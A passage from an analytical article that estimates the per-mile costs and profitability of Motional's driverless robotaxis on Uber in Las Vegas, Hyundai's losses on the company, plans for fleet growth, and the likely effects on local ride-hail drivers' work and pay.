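Zoox's record suggests that this is realistic for Las Vegas. Gioino reports that Zoox runs roughly 50 cars on the Strip and has driven more than 3 million miles in the city since 2025, and mentions reports of up to 350,000 rides. At 20 rides per car per day, 50 cars would take 350 days to give 350,000 rides, and 3 million miles over the same period would be about 170 miles per car per day. The comparison is rough because the size of Zoox's fleet changed during that time.

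Suppose riders pay $3 a mile, or $15 for a five-mile trip. Apart from the ten-hour day, the figures in this table are assumptions:

| Cost | Assumption | Per day | Per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $45,000, spread over five years | $25 | $0.25 |
| Sensors and computers | $75,000, spread over five years | $41 | $0.41 |
| Energy | 60 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents | $9 | $0.09 |
| Cleaning, depot and maintenance | $25 a day plus 10 cents a mile | $40 | $0.40 |
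| Insurance | $12,000 a year | $33 | $0.33 |
| Remote staff | One agent for ten cars, at $40 an hour | $40 | $0.40 |
| Uber's commission | 25% of fares | $75 | $0.75 |
| Total | | $263 | $2.63 |

The car earns $300 a day in fares, of which $37 is left after the car's own costs. Motional would have to use that $37 to pay for engineers, mapping, testing and everything else that isn't tied to one car.

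The price of the sensors and computers is probably the least certain entry. If they cost $200,000 per car instead of $75,000, the total cost would rise to $3.32 per paid mile and the car would lose money even on a good day. The figure for Uber's commission is also a guess, because the two companies have not disclosed how they divide the fare. Uber might accept a smaller share for a while to get more robotaxis onto its app.

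The example also assumes that every car works every day. According to Particle News (2026), Motional had about 109 vehicles early in the year and ran 50 to 65 of them daily across two shifts. Some of the others were presumably test cars or in for repairs. If a commercial fleet had one idle car for each working one, the working car would have to earn back the price of both, which would add $66 a day and raise the cost per paid mile to $3.29.

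### How busy the cars and the agents need to be

Most of these costs are the same whether the car is full or empty. If *m* is the number of paid miles a day and *k* the number of cars per remote agent, then

cost per paid mile = (124 + 400/k) / m + 0.99

The $124 covers the vehicle, its sensors and computers, insurance, and the fixed part of cleaning and depot costs. The $400 is one agent's cost for ten hours. The last term combines Uber's 75 cents with 24 cents for energy and maintenance. The formula gives these results:

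| Cars per agent | 50 paid miles a day | 100 paid miles a day | 150 paid miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.47 | $6.23 | $4.48 |
| 3 | $6.14 | $3.56 | $2.71 |
| 10 | $4.27 | $2.63 | $2.08 |
| 30 | $3.74 | $2.36 | $1.91 |

With ten cars per agent, a car breaks even at about 82 paid miles a day. With three, it needs 128. With one, the company would still need a worker for every car, and each car would have to drive about 260 paid miles a day, which is impossible in ten hours on the Strip.

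The gains from sharing agents shrink quickly, though. At 100 paid miles a day, going from three cars per agent to ten saves 93 cents a mile, but going from ten to 30 saves only 27 cents. Beyond that point, Motional would do better to keep its cars busier. A much higher ratio might also be unwise, since many cars can request help at the same time, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

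A small fleet can't have a high ratio of cars to agents. If Motional always keeps two agents on duty so that one can take a break, a fleet of 20 has at most ten cars per agent.

Reaching 150 paid miles would be hard on the current timetable, because the car would have to complete 30 trips in ten hours. Longer service hours are the obvious solution. If the 30 trips took 15 hours, the agents would cost more, but the total would still be only $2.22 per paid mile.

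Driving style also affects the number of trips. Heungsu Kim, who heads global strategy at Hyundai and Kia, told Asia Business Daily (2026) that some robotaxi companies apply traffic laws flexibly, while Motional's policy is strict compliance. Strict compliance is easier to defend after a crash, but it makes each trip a little longer on streets where everyone else drives slightly above the limit. This could mean one or two fewer fares per car each day.

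Driving fewer empty miles also saves money. Hyundai Motor Group's *The Road to Commercializing Level 4 Autonomy* (2026), an interview with Major, mentions plans to improve "pre-positioning", which means choosing where free cars wait for their next passenger. A car that waits near a casino where a show is about to end will reach its next rider sooner. The saving in energy and tyres is small, at 16 cents per empty mile in the example, but the car also gains time for another paid trip.

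The cost of support cars could exceed all of these savings. If Motional still has staff following each driverless car on the Strip, and each staff member costs $30 an hour, ten hours of escort would add $3 to every paid mile. That would double the cost of the ride, not including the second vehicle. An escort for half of the day would still turn the small surplus into a large loss. The economics of the launch therefore depend more on whether Motional has dropped the support cars than on the price of a lidar.

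### Compared with a human-driven Uber mile

If a human driver did the same 20 trips for the same fares, Uber would keep 75 cents of the $3, on the same assumed commission. The car would cost the driver perhaps 70 cents a mile, the US tax allowance for business driving in 2025. Including empty miles, that comes to $1.05 per paid mile.

| Where the $3 goes | Human driver | Motional car |
|---|---|---|
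| Uber | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Car, energy, upkeep and insurance | $1.05 | $1.07 |
| Sensors and computers | – | $0.41 |
| Remote staff | – | $0.40 |
| Left over | $1.20 for the driver | $0.37 for Motional |

In this example, Motional replaces $1.20 of a driver's income with 81 cents' worth of equipment and remote staff. The saving is modest and could vanish. A driver with a cheap used hybrid might spend 40 cents a mile instead of 70, and could then accept a lower fare than Motional could.

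The two also differ in who bears the loss on a slow day. If demand halves and a car gets only 50 paid miles, a human driver earns $60 for ten hours and Uber loses only its commission on the missing trips. A Motional car loses about $64, because the sensors, insurance and agents still cost the same. Human drivers can also log off when business is poor. They give Uber a flexible reserve that costs it very little when idle, which a robotaxi fleet can't easily match.

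A robotaxi fleet should therefore be cheapest at serving the demand that is there every day, and human drivers at covering the peaks.

### What Motional has cost Hyundai so far

Edaily, a South Korean business news outlet, has compiled Motional's net losses from Korean company filings. The dollar figures below are converted at 1,460 won to the dollar, roughly the rate in early 2026. They understate the losses in earlier years, when the won was stronger.

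| Period | Net loss, billion won | Approximately, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 231.5 | $160 million |
| 2021 | 516.2 | $350 million |
| 2022 | 751.7 | $510 million |
| 2023 | 803.7 | $550 million |
| 2024 | 368.8 | $250 million |
| 2025 | 502.1 | $340 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | 135.0 | $90 million |

The loss fell by more than half in 2024, when Motional cut its staff and stopped carrying passengers. It rose by 36% in 2025, although the company had no public service that year. Rebuilding the driving system was evidently expensive, but less so than trying to launch in several cities before 2024. The loss in the first quarter of 2026 was slightly larger than the quarterly average for 2025.

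Motional's losses since 2020 total 3.3 trillion won, or about $2.3 billion. Hyundai Motor Group had invested about $3.4 billion in the company by January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a company may not immediately record equipment spending as a loss, and part of Hyundai's outlay may have gone to Aptiv for its Motional shares rather than to Motional.

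Dallas Express' *Hyundai's $1.5B Bet Puts Robots And Robotaxis In Focus* (2026) reports a smaller figure of 2.21 trillion won in equity-method losses over five years. The figure covers three Hyundai affiliates, including Motional and the air taxi developer Supernal. It can still be lower than Motional's own total because it counts only Hyundai's share of the losses, which was half until 2024.

Motional pays its staff partly in stock, which saves cash. In 2026 it issued about $39.5 million of securities to give employees restricted stock units, which are shares that they typically receive only if they stay for a set time. Edaily reports that this was 14% more, in won, than the previous grant in December 2024, and describes it as an attempt to keep key people while the company shifts from research towards return on investment. If Motional still has a little over 800 employees, the grant averages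 nearly $50,000 each, though the shares will keep that value only if investors remain confident in the company.

The December service hardly changes these accounts. Twenty cars that each take $300 a day bring in $6,000 before Uber's commission, or about $2.2 million a year. Motional lost more than that every three days in early 2026. At a surplus of $37 a day per car, it would need about 27,000 cars to cover a loss of $1 million a day. If each car managed 150 paid miles within the ten hours, the surplus would be nearly $138 a day and about 7,300 cars would be enough. A larger company would also have larger overheads, so these fleet sizes are probably too low.

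Hyundai may want returns beyond robotaxi fares. Major told George that she eventually sees the technology "on everybody's own car", and George raised the possibility that Motional could license it to other companies. If Hyundai could sell even a simpler version in its ordinary cars, the Las Vegas service would have value as a test site even while it lost money.

But Motional's technology and Hyundai's Korean self-driving technology aren't compatible yet. In *정의선 콕 집은 현대차 모셔널, 美서 완전 무인 아이오닉 5 띄웠다*, 정 (2026) reports Chung as saying that Motional's cars carry radar and lidar, while the self-driving cars Hyundai is developing in Korea use only cameras. Chung said that the group might harmonise the two later and was considering several approaches. Motional's recordings and operating experience could help the Korean project, but Hyundai can't simply put a planner trained on lidar measurements into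 a car without lidar.

Hyundai's patience is an advantage for Motional. George argues that Hyundai is better insulated from quarterly pressure than American carmakers, and notes that General Motors lost $10 billion on Cruise before closing it. Motional has lost less than a quarter of that, but still enough that Hyundai could reasonably stop funding the company if the cars do not become much cheaper to run.

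### From two dozen cars to hundreds

정 puts the launch fleet at fewer than 12 cars rather than fewer than two dozen. Both could be correct, since 11 is also fewer than 24, or somebody may have mistranslated "two dozen" into Korean as "a dozen". With 11 cars, the service could offer about 220 trips a day instead of 400.

Motional expects its fleet, including test cars, to reach the hundreds by the end of 2026, according to AiSeek. Even 200 vehicles would be nearly double the 109 that Particle News reported early in the year. Each new car that joins the public service will need an inspection, a depot space and enough remote staff.

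Dnistran reports that the number of Motional cars on Uber's app will grow gradually by the end of the year, while 정 describes an expansion over the coming months. The second timetable seems safer because less than four weeks of the year remain. More growth in Las Vegas is due in 2027, and Pittsburgh is Motional's next planned city. Uber's permit allows 1,000 cars, so regulation is unlikely to limit Motional's growth.

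Cost is the more likely obstacle. AiSeek reports that faster growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers and on a next-generation vehicle that Motional expects to develop with Hyundai. In the example above, halving the price of the sensors and computers would save only about 21 cents per paid mile, but it would lower the break-even point from 82 paid miles a day to 71. That would help in quieter districts and smaller cities.

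The saving matters more when a company buys many cars at once. A thousand cars at $120,000 each cost $120 million before they earn anything. With half-price sensors and computers, they would cost $82.5 million. The company would also lose less money if it had to retire the fleet early because the hardware became outdated, which is quite likely as companies keep installing larger neural networks.

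If Motional waits for the new vehicle and adds few Ioniq 5s, it will collect little driverless mileage and its fixed costs will stay spread over a tiny fleet. But any Ioniq 5 it adds now might be obsolete in a few years. A sensible compromise would be a moderate expansion in 2027, with enough cars to learn from their driverless mileage but few enough that Motional could write them off. Motional has not named a date or a price for the new vehicle, so it is unclear how long that phase would last.

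AiSeek reports that Major thinks the industry has not yet worked out how to make commercial Level 4 driving profitable. In January she told George that the idea of building one driverless system and then suddenly deploying it everywhere "wasn't proving to be a reality". Hyundai's July interview also presents profitable operation as the next thing robotaxi companies have to prove. Large driving models may make it cheaper to prepare the software for a new city, but operators will still have to pay for cleaning and insuring the cars.

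Better software could reduce some running costs indirectly. A car that handles more situations without help needs fewer agents, and a safer car should eventually cost less to insure. If better software doubled the number of cars per agent from 10 to 20 and cut insurance costs by a third, the car would cost 31 cents less per paid mile, a larger saving than halving the price of its sensors and computers would bring.

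### How much driving work is at stake

Clark County's drivers are hard to count. Taxi companies have payrolls, but most people who drive for Uber or Lyft are independent contractors, and the federal survey of wages by occupation leaves out the self-employed. A count of registered drivers would overstate the workforce, because it would count someone who drives only on the weekend of the Formula 1 race the same as someone who drives 50 hours a week.

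The amount of work is easier to estimate. Gioino reports that Las Vegas had 38.5 million visitors in 2025. One taxi or ride-hail trip per visitor would come to about 105,000 trips a day. The true number could well be higher, since many visitors take a ride from the airport and another back, and the county also has roughly 2.5 million residents. But many visitors share a ride or arrive in their own car.

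At two trips an hour, 105,000 daily trips would take about 53,000 hours of work a day, equal to about 9,200 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. More people than that do the work, because many drive part-time.

Earnings are just as uncertain. The driver in the cost example makes $1.20 per paid mile after expenses, or $12 an hour at ten paid miles an hour. With the cheaper car, the driver would make $16.50 an hour. Nevada's minimum wage is $12 an hour, but it applies to employees, not independent contractors. Real earnings vary considerably with the time of day, the season, tips and the car, so these figures only illustrate how thin the margin can be.

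The following table compares different robotaxi fleets with that market, assuming 20 trips per car per day:

| Robotaxis carrying passengers | Trips a day | Share of 105,000 trips | Full-time driving jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (about Motional's launch fleet) | 400 | 0.4% | 35 |
| 300 | 6,000 | 6% | 525 |
| 2,500 (what Tesla would be happy to deploy within a year) | 50,000 | 47% | 4,400 |
| 7,100 (all Las Vegas permits combined) | 142,000 | 135% | More than the whole market |

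If the real market is twice as large, each of these shares would be half as large. Even then, Motional's launch fleet would have a negligible share of the market, while a fleet of thousands would have a noticeable one. Drivers would barely notice 400 trips spread over the city, because the number of trips varies by more than that between a busy Friday and a quiet Tuesday.

The last row is unrealistic unless robotaxis attract a great many new riders, and AiSeek reports that observers don't expect companies to reach the permit ceilings in 2027. But it seems quite possible that all companies together will have 2,500 robotaxis within a few years, which would be enough to change the local market.

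#### What would happen to drivers' pay

Ride-hail drivers usually lose work through a decline in trips rather than layoffs. If robotaxis took 10% of the trips and the same number of drivers stayed online, each would complete 1.8 trips an hour instead of two, and hourly pay would fall from $12 to $10.80. Some drivers would then quit or drive less, and those who remained would get more trips. Hourly pay might recover almost completely while total work stayed lower. A study of only active drivers' hourly earnings could show no harm, even if hundreds of people had lost their main income.

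Human drivers would probably lose a larger share of their trips in quiet hours than in busy ones. Suppose a district has 100 requests an hour on a quiet afternoon and 300 after a big concert, and robotaxis can serve 80 an hour. If Uber fills the robotaxis first, human drivers lose 80% of the afternoon trips but only 27% of those after the concert. Someone who drives for a few hours on busy nights might hardly be affected, while someone who relies on steady daytime fares to pay off a car could lose most of their income.

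Motional's present limits on area and hours protect some drivers, because they leave airport trips, longer journeys and the late nightlife to humans.

These estimates come from assumed trip numbers, not from measurements of drivers' pay in Las Vegas or anywhere else. Paid driverless rides began in Las Vegas only in August 2026, when Zoox started charging, so nobody has had time to measure a lasting effect there. There is far more data from San Francisco and Phoenix, where Waymo has carried passengers for years.

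Waymo's effect on drivers' earnings would be hard to isolate. If earnings fell after Waymo arrived, the cause might be weaker tourism or more drivers, and if they rose, they might have risen more without Waymo. A good study would follow the same drivers over time, compare places and hours with many robotaxis to similar ones with few, and include people who stopped driving. It would still miss part of the effect, because drivers who lose trips in one district move to the next and compete with the drivers already there.

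Uber could do much of this for Las Vegas, since it knows how long drivers wait between trips in each area. But with 20 Motional cars, the effect would be far too small to detect.

### The drivers' case and the companies' case

Drivers and their unions argue that robotaxis take work from people who have few alternatives and have often borrowed money for their cars. The Teamsters union, which represents many American truck and delivery drivers, has campaigned in several states for laws requiring a human operator in self-driving vehicles.

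The argument about jobs is weak against Motional's launch, because the cars replace the work of perhaps 35 full-time drivers and removing the safety operators may have affected about as many people. It is much stronger as a warning about the next few years, because the 2,500-car fleet would do the work of about 4,400 full-time drivers, and the people who now do that work would not share in the cars' profits.

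A human-operator law would protect these jobs mainly by making robotaxis unprofitable. At $30 an hour, the operator would add $3 to the cost of each paid mile, bringing the total to $5.63. No company would run a large fleet at that cost if riders paid $3 a mile. The union can also defend such a law on safety grounds, which is reasonable given how little public evidence there is for Motional's safety. But if a robotaxi fleet eventually proved safer than human drivers, the law would preserve driving jobs but result in more injuries.

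Robotaxi companies usually reply that they create new jobs, which is true. Gioino reports that Tesla is spending $3.1 million to convert a 37,000-square-foot building in the Las Vegas valley and is hiring local robotaxi staff. Motional employs remote agents, cleaners, technicians and field staff.

There will almost certainly be fewer of these jobs than of the old ones. In the cost example, each car uses one hour of an agent's time a day. If cleaning, charging and repairs take another hour, two hours of paid work replace ten hours of driving. For the 2,500-car fleet, about 875 full-time jobs would replace 4,400. The new jobs may well be better, with regular wages and benefits, but a 60-year-old taxi driver won't necessarily get one. If operating costs fall because each agent looks after more cars, the number of new jobs per car will fall too.

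Robotaxis have not yet brought lower fares. Motional only matches Uber's ordinary fares, and Zoox prices its rides like Uber Comfort, which costs more than UberX. This is not surprising, since a company with a small fleet has no reason to offer a discount if it can fill its cars at the normal price.

Fares could fall later. With the costs in the example, Motional could cut its fare by 16%, to $2.51 a mile, and break even on each car, but it would have nothing left for engineering. At 150 paid miles a day and 30 cars per agent, the break-even fare would be about $1.54, roughly half the present fare. Large savings for riders therefore depend on the same big, busy fleets that would displace the most drivers. They also depend on competition, because a company without rivals could keep the savings.

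The case for wider access is also mixed. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, said at the launch that putting Motional's cars on the app gives more people a chance to experience the technology, as 정 reports. That is true, but it doesn't give people transport they lacked, because the cars run where and when an Uber is already easy to get. A hotel cleaner who finishes work at 2 a.m. and lives far from the Strip gains nothing from the December service.

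Blind passengers could benefit from robotaxis even in well-served areas. They have long complained that drivers refuse to take their guide dogs, which wouldn't happen in a car without a driver. Motional's spoken instructions and automatic doors should help too. For other disabled passengers, a driverless car can be worse because nobody is there to fold a walking frame or help with a seat belt. An Ioniq 5 without a ramp also can't carry someone who has to stay in a wheelchair, so Uber would still need human drivers with adapted vans. If robotaxis took those drivers' easier trips, Uber would have to pay them enough to stay.
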